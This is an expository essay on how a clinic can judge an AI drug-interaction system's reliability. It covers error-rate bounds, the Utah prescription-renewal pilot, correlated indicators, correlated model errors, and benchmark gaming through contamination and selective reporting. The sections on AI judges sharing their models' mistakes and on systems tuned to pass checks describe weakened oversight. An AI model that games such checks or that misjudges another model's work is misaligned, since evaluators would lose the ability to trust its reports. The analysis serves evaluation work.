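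After those 500 patients, a doctor will check at least 10% of the acne prescriptions once a month. If the checked prescriptions are a random sample, 300 without a mistake put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, whether the system wrote 3,000 prescriptions or 30,000. Sampling is therefore an efficient way to measure the error rate, but it does little to protect individual patients, since up to nine in ten faulty prescriptions would never be reviewed.

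### Cases that differ from future use

The rule of three gives a valid bound only if the checked cases resemble future ones. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and warn that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

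Doctronic's earlier evidence came from a different kind of patient. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a July 2025 company study of urgent-care cases, in which the system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99% of cases, although its diagnosis matched in only four out of five. The study helped convince the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely. But an urgent-care patient usually has a new complaint, whereas a renewal patient may have taken the same drug for years and now have failing kidneys. The pilot's 91% approval rate and the study's 99% measure different things, so the system did not necessarily do worse in the pilot, but nobody could have worked out the pilot's rate from the study's.

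The cases also have to be independent. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system has overlooked a patient's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake with all three. A perfect record on 250 prescriptions for 100 patients would therefore be weaker evidence than one on 250 prescriptions for 250 patients.

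### Mistakes that nobody notices

A record without known mistakes is different from a record without mistakes. If someone notices each mistake with probability d, the rule of three puts a bound on pd, the rate of noticed mistakes, instead of p. The bound on the true error rate is then:

p ≈ 3/(nd)

When people notice only one mistake in ten, 300 apparently perfect answers give a bound of 10%, not 1%.

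In Utah's first phase, doctors reviewed every renewal, but they judged whether it was appropriate from the information the AI system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a herbal remedy, a doctor could approve the renewal without knowing anything was missing. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. Stanford Law School noted in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation, but the state has since started an independent review.

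Later harm is even easier to miss. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report any harm from a prescription renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who collapses at home and goes to a hospital may never tell Doctronic, and the hospital may attribute the collapse to the illness instead of the drug. A lack of reported incidents is more informative if someone has followed up with the patients.

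### What an update does to the record

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to repair one fault can introduce another, with no limit to how much worse the new one might be. In some large programs with a long history of repairs, a further repair was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be confident that a repair has done no damage seems to be running the new version for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

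On the strictest reading, the count restarts at zero with every update. If the clinic asks 20 questions a day and the developer replaces the model every three months, the clinic collects about 1,250 answers from each version. Even after decades without a mistake, the bound on the current version's error rate would never fall below 0.24%.

An update deserves more suspicion when it lets a system decide cases that it used to pass to a person. In Utah, doctors judged that the system had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and Doctronic's other founder said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The company would need to measure the new approvals separately, because they would be requests that the old version had passed to a doctor, and the good record on approved renewals contains no cases like them.

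In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, warns that once people have adopted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the system faced at first.

Restarting the count is probably too severe when a developer changes only the colour of a button, but a newly trained model could give a different answer to any question. The clinic can recover part of its record by asking the new version the questions that a pharmacist has already checked. If the new version reaches a different conclusion on 40 of 3,000 old questions, the pharmacist has to read only those 40 answers. She would then know its error rate on the old questions, assuming that her original marking was right and the developer hadn't used the questions in training. The comparison would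 provide no evidence about drugs released after she wrote the questions.

### Claims that anyone can check later

The clinic needs a pharmacist to mark most answers now, but it may be able to judge some of them itself later. Goldman observed that a claim can be esoteric (only experts can check it) when an expert makes it and exoteric (others can check it too) afterwards. Grundmann gives the example of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain day. Hardly anyone else could make the prediction, but anyone can check it by looking up on that day. Similarly, the owner of a broken machine may be unable to judge a mechanic's plan for repairing it, but she can see whether the machine runs afterwards.

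Grundmann thinks this helps only in some fields. Experts in some subjects make few predictions, he says, and when scientists confirm predictions in laboratories, outsiders often can't understand the results. He also points out that treating successful predictions as a sign of true theories assumes a realist view of science, which some philosophers reject. This last limit matters little to the clinic, which could use an AI system that was right about patients for the wrong theoretical reasons, as long as it went on being right. Ptolemy's predictions of the planets' positions were useful even though he put the Earth at the centre.

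Forecasting suits Goldman's idea best, because the outcome of an election or a football match becomes public. The rule of three doesn't apply directly, though, since a forecast of 70% isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Forecasters have to be compared by their average scores over many questions. If a system's average Brier score is 0.02 better than a human forecaster's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, about 216 independent questions are needed to bring the 95% margin of error down to the size of the difference. Questions about the same election aren't independent, so ten of them would count as far fewer than ten.

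Model updates are a particular problem for forecasting records. A question about next year's inflation takes a year to resolve, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The old question isn't a fair test of the new model, because its training data may include the result.

In mathematics, people can check a proof without waiting for later events to show whether it was right. If the proof is in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step, so someone who needs the theorem doesn't have to know how often the AI system has been right before. If a system produced 100 formal proofs and only 40 passed, its users could still rely on those 40.

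Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof about software applies only to a formal description of it, which may not match the software itself. Similarly, a mathematician still has to confirm that a formally checked statement is the theorem she wanted. An outsider has to rely on specialists to find errors in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. A good record on formally checked proofs is weak evidence about the unchecked ones if people chose the easier results for formal checking.

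Medicine falls well short of both fields because the outcomes that matter to a patient, though often visible to anyone, are a poor guide to whether a particular answer was right. If the system warns the doctor about a pair of drugs and she prescribes something else, nobody learns what the pair would have done to that patient. If the system wrongly calls a pair safe, the patient may take both drugs and happen to come to no harm.

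Suppose a dangerous pair harms one in 20 of the patients who take it, and the clinic notices all such harm. The clinic follows 300 patients whose combinations the system called safe, and none is harmed. With d = 1/20, the upper bound on the share of "safe" answers that were wrong is 3/(300 × 0.05), or 20%. The clinic would have to follow 6,000 patients to reach a bound of 1%, whereas a pharmacist who recognised every mistake could reach it by marking 300 answers. But following patients can reveal an interaction that no pharmacist yet knows about.

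## Whether several indicators together prove more than one

The clinic is unlikely to have 6,000 patients to follow or 30,000 marked answers. It may have only a good score on a published test, consistent answers to repeated questions and the approval of a few pharmacists. How much these three indicators prove together depends mostly on whether they could all mislead the clinic for the same reason.

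### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If C means that the system is competent and E is something the clinic observes, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the system is competent than if it is not.

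Suppose one in five of the systems on sale is competent in drug interactions. The clinic's prior probability that a system is competent is 0.2, and its prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A competent system shows each of the three indicators with probability 0.8, and an incompetent one with probability 0.2, so each indicator has a likelihood ratio of 4. One indicator raises the odds to 1 and the probability to 0.5.

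If the indicators are independent, the clinic can multiply their likelihood ratios:

0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

Odds of 16 are a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94. Three indicators that are each fairly weak have made the clinic quite confident.

The multiplication requires only that the indicators be independent among competent systems and also among incompetent ones. For example, if the clinic knew that a system was incompetent, learning that it had passed the published test should not make the pharmacists' approval any more likely. Across all systems, the indicators will still tend to occur together, because competent systems usually show most of them.

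At the opposite extreme, the indicators all carry the same information. The pharmacists may have approved the system only because they saw its test score, and the developer may have measured consistency by giving the same test twice. The clinic then has only one indicator, described in three ways, so the probability stays at 0.5.

### A common cause and the ceiling it sets

Complete copies are fairly easy to spot. A common cause, a single factor that produces several indicators at once, is harder to notice. Suppose that with probability 0.1 an incompetent system shows every indicator anyway, for instance because its developer tuned it to pass exactly these checks. In the other 90% of cases, its indicators are independent as before. The probabilities of seeing all three are:

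P(all three | C) = 0.8³ = 0.512

P(all three | not C) = 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2³) = 0.1072

The likelihood ratio falls from 64 to 0.512/0.1072, or about 4.8. The odds rise to about 1.19 and the probability to 0.54. A one-in-ten chance of a common cause removes nearly all the evidence the clinic gained from its second and third indicators.

More indicators of the same kind would not help much. The probability that a competent system shows all of them is at most 1, and the probability that an incompetent system does is at least 0.1. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/0.1 = 10, however many indicators there are. The odds that the system is competent can't exceed 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71.

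These indicators cannot reach even 0.71. To approach it, competent systems would have to show each indicator nearly every time, but here they miss each one a fifth of the time.

| Indicators checked, all present | Independent | Copies of one | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

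In the last column, the probability of competence peaks at three indicators and then falls. A competent system has about an 11% chance of showing all ten, and an incompetent one has a 10% chance. Seeing all ten therefore leaves the probability of competence close to what it was before the clinic saw any indicators.

In this model, a missing indicator can raise the probability that the system is competent. If the system shows three indicators out of four, the common cause can't be present, because it would have produced all four. The probability of competence is then 0.82, compared with 0.50 for a system that shows all four. In practice a common cause would sometimes miss an indicator too, so the clinic shouldn't treat a failed check as good news. But it has some reason to be suspicious of a system that does well on everything its developer chose to report.

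Two kinds of evidence would raise the ceiling. One is a check that the common cause does not affect, such as a test that a pharmacist wrote last week and has not shared. Suppose competent systems pass it with probability 0.8 and incompetent ones with probability 0.2, whether or not the common cause is present. If the system passes, the odds that it is competent rise from 1.19 to 4.78, a probability of 0.83, and the ceiling rises from 0.71 to 0.91.

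The other kind is evidence about the common cause. If an auditor examined the training data and lowered the probability of the common cause from 0.1 to 0.01, the three original indicators would raise the probability of competence to 0.88, and the ceiling would be 0.96. In general, if a is the probability that an incompetent system shows every indicator anyway, the likelihood ratio of all the indicators together can't exceed 1/a. Someone who starts from odds of 0.25 and wants to be 99% sure of competence needs a likelihood ratio of 396, so a would have to be below about 0.25%.

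The numbers in this example are invented, and a clinic would struggle to estimate the real ones. Even without them, the clinic can see that it would gain more from one check the developer can't influence than from seven more that the developer can.

### When a second report from the same source is worth more

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, which many philosophers of science have accepted, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. The copies in the example behave as the thesis predicts. However, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) showed that the thesis can fail when the sources of evidence may be unreliable.

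Their model, which they developed further in a 2003 book, treats an unreliable source as a randomizer. A simple version shows how it works. Suppose a reviewer is reliable with probability r = 0.2, in which case she approves a system exactly when it is competent. Otherwise she approves any system with probability a = 0.2, as if she were rolling a die each time. The clinic can get two approvals from one reviewer, on separate occasions, or one approval each from two reviewers. The likelihood ratios are:

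One reviewer twice: [r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²] = 0.232/0.032 = 7.25

Two reviewers once each: [(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)]² = (0.36/0.16)² ≈ 5.06

From a prior of 0.2, the single reviewer raises the probability of competence to 0.64, while the two reviewers raise it only to 0.56. A reviewer who approves at random would rarely approve twice, so her second approval is evidence that she is reliable, which also makes her first approval stronger evidence of competence. With two reviewers, the clinic gets less evidence about the reliability of each. In this version, one reviewer is better whenever r/(1 − r) is less than 1 − 2a. This is possible only if a reviewer is more likely to be unreliable than reliable and, when unreliable, approves less than half the time.

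The philosopher François Claveau objected to the randomizer. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), he models an unreliable source as systematically biased, so an unreliable reviewer would either always approve or always disapprove. A reviewer's second approval therefore adds nothing to her first. The probability stays at 0.36 however often the clinic asks the same reviewer, but approvals from two independent reviewers still raise it to 0.56.

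Claveau's assumption fits AI systems better in the cases that matter most to the clinic. If a published test is misleading because its questions were in the training data, it will mislead in the same direction every time. Random errors matter less because the clinic can reduce them by repeating the test.

His change does not fully rescue the thesis. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that it can fail even if the source is probably reliable, when the varied evidence concerns different consequences of a hypothesis. For example, a clinic might judge a system by two difficult feats, such as predicting an interaction before anyone has published it. A competent system achieves each with probability 0.3 and an incompetent one with probability 0.05. The clinic hears the results from a colleague. There is a 90% chance that she reports accurately, a 5% chance that she always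 reports success, and a 5% chance that she always reports failure.

When she reports that the system achieved one feat, the probability of competence rises from 0.2 to 0.46. If she then reports that it achieved the other too, the probability falls to 0.39. Even a competent system would achieve both only 9% of the time, so the 5% chance that she always reports success becomes a serious alternative explanation for her reports. As in the table, a longer run of good results makes the common cause more plausible.

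Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* is more favourable to it. In its model, reliable instruments also make random errors, and the thesis fails in considerably fewer cases than in the earlier models. It holds in most of the realistic cases, where biased instruments are strongly biased. For the clinic, two reviewers will therefore usually be better than one, provided that different things would make them wrong.

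### Diversity as the elimination of rivals

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach doubts that independence is the right way to describe useful variety. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant moving in water. He suspected that their unusual shape was the cause, so he tried pollen from other plants, which also moved. He then tried inorganic materials, including a fragment of the Sphinx, to rule out a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the movement came from inside the liquid.

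These experiments were far from independent. Two of them might use the same liquid, container and lighting and differ only in the particles, so if the lighting made one misleading, the other probably was too. But changing from pollen to stone still gave Brown the variety he needed, because it removed one rival explanation.

Schupbach therefore counts a new test as relevantly different if the favoured hypothesis would explain a positive result well, while a surviving rival would explain a negative one well. He measures how well a hypothesis h explains an observation e with a formula that he developed with Jan Sprenger:

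[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

The result ranges from −1 to 1. After the clinic's three indicators, the probability is 0.54 that the system is competent, 0.43 that it is incompetent and the common cause is present, and only 0.03 that it is incompetent and was lucky. The clinic therefore needs to rule out the common cause as the rival explanation.

The common cause guarantees a fourth indicator of the old kind, so it explains that indicator perfectly, with a score of 1. Competence scores −0.24, because the fourth indicator makes competence less likely. The pharmacist's unseen test distinguishes competence from the common cause much better. Competence scores 0.56 as an explanation of a pass, and the common cause scores 0.63 as an explanation of a failure.

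The clinic can apply the idea without calculating any of these scores. To check whether the system has memorised the published questions, a pharmacist can write new ones on the same subjects and mark them in the same way. The two tests would share most of their possible faults, but memorisation would explain success on only the published one. To check whether the system merely repeats the interaction checker, she can ask it about combinations that the checker leaves out.

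Elimination works only on rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Brown's successors had decades to suggest alternatives, but the clinic has to decide this year. The possibility of an unknown common cause still limits how much the indicators can prove together, though the limit is higher when such a cause is less likely. The method also requires someone who knows which alternatives are plausible. Levy doubts whether outsiders can judge independence, and the same doubt applies to whether they can list the rival explanations.

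### Safety arguments with two strands

Engineers face the same problem when they assess software for aircraft or nuclear plants. A British defence standard suggested supporting a safety claim with two separate arguments, one from logical proof and one from statistical testing. Littlewood and Wright built a probability model of this practice in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), applying it to the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

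The testing argument is that the system has handled thousands of cases without a failure. It relies on an oracle, the engineering term for whatever decides if an output is right. The proof argument is that someone has verified the program against its specification, so it relies on the specification being correct. An assessor who doubts the specification has reason to doubt the oracle too, because the same misunderstanding may have affected both.

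In one of their examples, each argument alone leaves the assessor with a 12% doubt about the claim. If the arguments were independent, multiplying the doubts would give 1.4%. In the model, the two together leave a doubt of 4.5%, about three times as much. The second argument is still well worth adding, since it removes almost two thirds of the original doubt.

How the doubts are linked can matter far more than their size. In another example, the assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle would certainly be right in that case, the two arguments together reduce the doubt to 0.02%. If the oracle would certainly be wrong, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much.

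The clinic could easily put itself in the worse position. Suppose the developer proves that its system reproduces a drug interaction database exactly, and the clinic then tests the system against the same database. If the database lacks a dangerous pair, the proof and the test will both still favour the system. If a pharmacist marked the test from other sources, the proof and the test would no longer both depend on that database.

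Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a successful second argument lowers confidence. In one, the assessor starts 80% confident in the claim. A successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. With both results, the assessor is only 96.7% confident, so adding the verification to the tests multiplies her doubt by about 90.

This happens because she believed beforehand that fewer than one in 100 systems built to a correct specification would be perfect, and that verification would pass hardly any of the rest. The model also assumes, pessimistically, that verification against a wrong specification always succeeds. A successful verification is therefore over 100 times more likely if the specification is wrong than if it is correct, and it raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to nearly 4%. This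 lowers her confidence in the oracle, so the tests are weaker evidence.

Littlewood and Wright say that some of these beliefs look unrealistic, and they take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice. The exact figures are contrived, but the effect also appeared in the clinic's example, which used ordinary numbers. A further good result lowers confidence whenever, given the evidence so far, it is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. After three good results in the clinic's example, a fourth has a probability of about 0.95 if the system is incompetent and 0.8 if it is competent.

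### How closely benchmark scores go together

Whether the clinic's situation is closer to 0.94 or to 0.54 depends partly on how AI systems' results go together in practice. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations among many scores. With one hidden quantity, the model is:

zᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is system i's standardised score on benchmark j, gᵢ is the system's general ability, and uᵢⱼ is the part of the score specific to that system on that benchmark. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly the benchmark reflects general ability. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

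Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) scored on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79. In the one-factor model, loadings of about 0.89 would produce this average. When Zhu extracted three factors, the leading one accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and the standard test for the number of factors supported only one factor.

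*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also finds that one factor accounts for most of the variance, 75% of the total across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports 65.6% for an earlier generation of models, with a weaker additional factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

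Some researchers build a single index on this pattern. Ho and colleagues put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one capability scale, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model one number. Such an index is convenient, but it assumes that capability has a single dimension, so it can't provide evidence that there is only one.

Highly correlated benchmarks can still be useful as separate evidence. If each benchmark measures competence with some random error, their scores will be highly correlated, but averaging them will still reduce the error. The correlations are a problem when something other than the competence in question produces them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for a model's size. According to Zhu, adjusting the scores for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to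 0.48.

Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used their release dates instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no real reduction. The general factor therefore seems to come partly from newer models doing better at nearly everything. The clinic will choose among systems released within a few months of one another, so it should expect their scores to correlate less strongly than scores on a leaderboard spanning several years.

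Consistency and calibration seem to be less correlated with accuracy than the benchmarks are with one another. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the least accurate of 15 agents was among the most consistent, and the most accurate agent's confidence hardly distinguished its successes from its failures. But a low correlation with other indicators isn't enough to make an indicator useful. If incompetent systems are as consistent as competent ones, consistency has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence of competence.

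### What a general factor leaves for one field

A strong general factor makes it easier to show that a system is good in general and harder to show that it is competent in one field. If the clinic wants to know about drug interactions, general ability could be a common cause of high scores in law, mathematics and programming, and of favourable opinions from many experts, even if the system is poor at rare combinations of medicines. Twelve such scores would have the same weakness as the ten indicators in the table.

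Zhu's study also indicates how much the general factor leaves unexplained. Four of the 12 benchmarks represent paid professional work or tasks that require using tools, and Zhu tried to predict each of them from the other 11. The average score on the others explained 77% of the variation and three factors explained 81%, so a single number does not capture all the structure. Three factors predicted better than the average with the best-fitting statistical methods, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own, though their subjects were at most loosely related.

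A prediction that explains 77% of the variation has a typical error of about half a standard deviation. If two systems' general scores are one standard deviation apart, the higher-scoring system will also do better on the remaining benchmark about 90% of the time, assuming independent and roughly normal errors. If the gap is only a quarter of a standard deviation, this falls to about 63%. A clinic choosing between two leading systems is probably closer to the second case, so it can learn little from their general scores about which is better with medicines.

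A better sign of competence in one field is a score higher than the system's general ability predicts. Suppose systems of a certain general ability usually get about 88% on tests of drug interactions, and this one gets 95%. General ability alone can't explain the extra seven points. They may come from knowledge of pharmacology, but also from luck or from having seen the questions. If the system does equally well on a second test, with new questions on the same subject, luck and prior exposure become much less likely explanations. None of Zhu's benchmarks tests drug interactions, so the gap between general and specific ability could be much larger or smaller in that subject.

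### Models that make the same mistakes

The clinic may want a second opinion from another AI system, since it costs almost nothing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how much such an opinion is worth. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

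On the smaller leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60% of the time on average. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more on the larger leaderboard and about 2 points more on the smaller one, and a shared architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion. Its measure of similarity also takes account of the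 probabilities models assign to each option.

A product's name can reveal little about how closely a model's errors match another's. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Random guessing is a low standard of comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who had never met would also choose the same ones. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the link with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the comparison will count this as a shared mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors because it makes fewer real ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier. If the link with accuracy is real, current models could be even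 more alike, but these data can't confirm it.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model marks another's work. Suppose a system gets 80 out of 100 questions right. The model judging it would get 90 right and accepts any answer that matches its own. If the judge's ten mistakes are all on questions the system also got wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer to six of them, the judge will credit the system with 86 right answers. If the system instead gets 95 right, its five mistakes are all on questions the judge also got wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer to three, the judge will credit it with only 93. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

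The clinic's questions often have only two possible answers, "safe" and "dangerous". Two systems that are both wrong about a pair must then give the same answer, so it matters only how often they are wrong about the same pairs. If each system has an error rate e, and both are wrong on a share s of the questions, the probability that an answer is right when the two agree is:

P(right | agree) = (1 − 2e + s) / (1 − 2e + 2s)

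Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and an answer they agree on is right 98.8% of the time. If half of each system's mistakes are shared, both are wrong on 5% of questions, and the figure falls to 94.4%. If all their mistakes are shared, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time, the same as an answer from one system.

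An outsider can measure this kind of dependence without knowing how either company trained its model. A pharmacist who has marked 500 of the first system's answers can mark the second system's answers to the same questions and count the mistakes the two systems share. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers. The clinic should repeat the count when either model changes.

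A second system can still save the pharmacist time. If each system gets 10% of questions wrong and half of those mistakes are shared, the two would disagree on about 100 of every 1,000 questions. By checking only those, she would find about 50 of the first system's 100 mistakes, compared with about ten if she checked 100 questions at random. The other 50 mistakes would be among the 900 answers on which the systems agreed, so she would also have to check a random sample of those.

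## How the indicators can be gamed

In the clinic's example, an incompetent system had a one-in-ten chance of showing every indicator anyway, which limited what the indicators could prove together. In practice, that chance depends partly on how easily developers can raise an indicator without raising the competence behind it. Doing this is called gaming, and developers can do it without intending to.

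### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019). He was writing about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). People now usually say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

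A simple model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how much harm this can do:

M = G + ξ

Suppose a system's score is its true accuracy plus an independent discrepancy, and both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4 points for accuracy and 3 points for the discrepancy. A system that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 6.4 points more accurate than average, because 4²/(4² + 3²) = 0.64. Anyone who picks the top scorer will expect too much of it but will still tend to get a good system.

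Choosing the system with the highest score works less well when large gaps between score and ability are more common than extreme ability. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, and 990 of them have scores that reflect their ability, up to 96%. The other ten have memorised the answer key, so they score 99% but answer only 70% of new questions correctly. A buyer who chooses the highest score will get one of those ten.

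Scores can be inflated without anyone intending it. Picking the top scorer exaggerates its quality even when every developer is honest. Bean and colleagues add that test questions are likely to get into training data even when developers act in good faith, and that researchers tend to keep whatever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark. Whether the inflation is deliberate matters for prevention, since the threat of a penalty deters only people who know they are inflating a score. But an inflated score of 95% is equally misleading to a clinic in either case.

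### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a system's training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect that data, but they can compare the system's score on a published test with its score on new questions of the same difficulty. If the system has memorised a share q of the published questions and gets a share a of unfamiliar ones right, then:

published score = q + (1 − q)a

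gap between the two scores = q(1 − a)

If a system has memorised three quarters of a published test and answers 80% of unfamiliar questions correctly, it will score 95% on that test and 80% on a new one.

The comparison works only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. To keep the difficulty similar, they matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Others solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two older models that could not have seen GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

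Some models, including nearly all those in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The leading models of 2024 did little or no worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either these models could solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones, or their developers had been more careful to keep the old problems out of the training data. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have taken that care with only its largest model.

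A system that gets 95% of new problems right can score at most five points higher on the test, even if it has memorised every answer. A small gap between the two scores is therefore poor evidence that the developer kept the test out of the training data, but good evidence that the test score is about right, which is what the clinic wants to know.

Newer comparisons have found larger gaps in programming. MaxxBench alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a replication in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. Part of these drops may have occurred because a new requirement can make a task harder as well as less familiar.

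Evidence is more direct when a model reproduces test material nobody gave it. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Hidden tests check vocal ranges that the instructions do not mention. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. An automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

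*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers four base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet adapted for users. After answering one test question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out others with their answers, reproducing 80.1% of GSM8K's test questions this way. Marking all of those wrong lowers its GSM8K score from 91.21% to 17.21%. Doing the same across 20 benchmarks drops it from first to last among the four models.

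That penalty understates ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions it did not reproduce and about 92% of those it did. If the two groups are equally hard, and the model had never seen the questions it did not reproduce, memorisation raised its GSM8K score by only about five points. The true effect could be larger, because a model can have seen a question without reproducing it.

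*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure by experiment. Each task offered four answers and gave no clue to the right one, so a model could only guess unless it had learnt a particular fact in training. Training on those facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gain, and changing their structure still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The clinic therefore can't make a fresh test by rephrasing published questions and should ask about different pairs of drugs. The size of the effect may differ on ordinary tests, where a system can also work out the answer.

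Contamination does not always raise a score. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that when the developers of an open model removed test material from part of its training data, some benchmark scores fell substantially but others did not change. On one programming benchmark, the model scored close to zero either way.

In medicine, researchers can test a model on cases published after its training data ends. On *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases but nearly ten points lower on newer ones. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on the newer cases than on the full set, though the largest drop was only 3.99%. Such drops reflect outdated medical knowledge as well as contamination. The clinic doesn't need to separate the two causes, because its future patients will also arrive after the training data ends.

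### Selective reporting

A developer can keep a test out of the training data and still mislead people by publishing only its best result. Suppose it makes 27 variants of a system, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests each on its own random sample of 500 questions. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The best of 27 independent results is on average about two standard errors above the true level. By publishing only that result, a developer could report a score of nearly 93% for a system that is right 90% of the time, and every figure in the report would be accurate.

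On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there shortly before releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they withdrew. To test how much luck could affect a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

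Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap. This is true, but it also means the difference may be due to chance, so a developer who publishes only the higher score exaggerates the model's quality.

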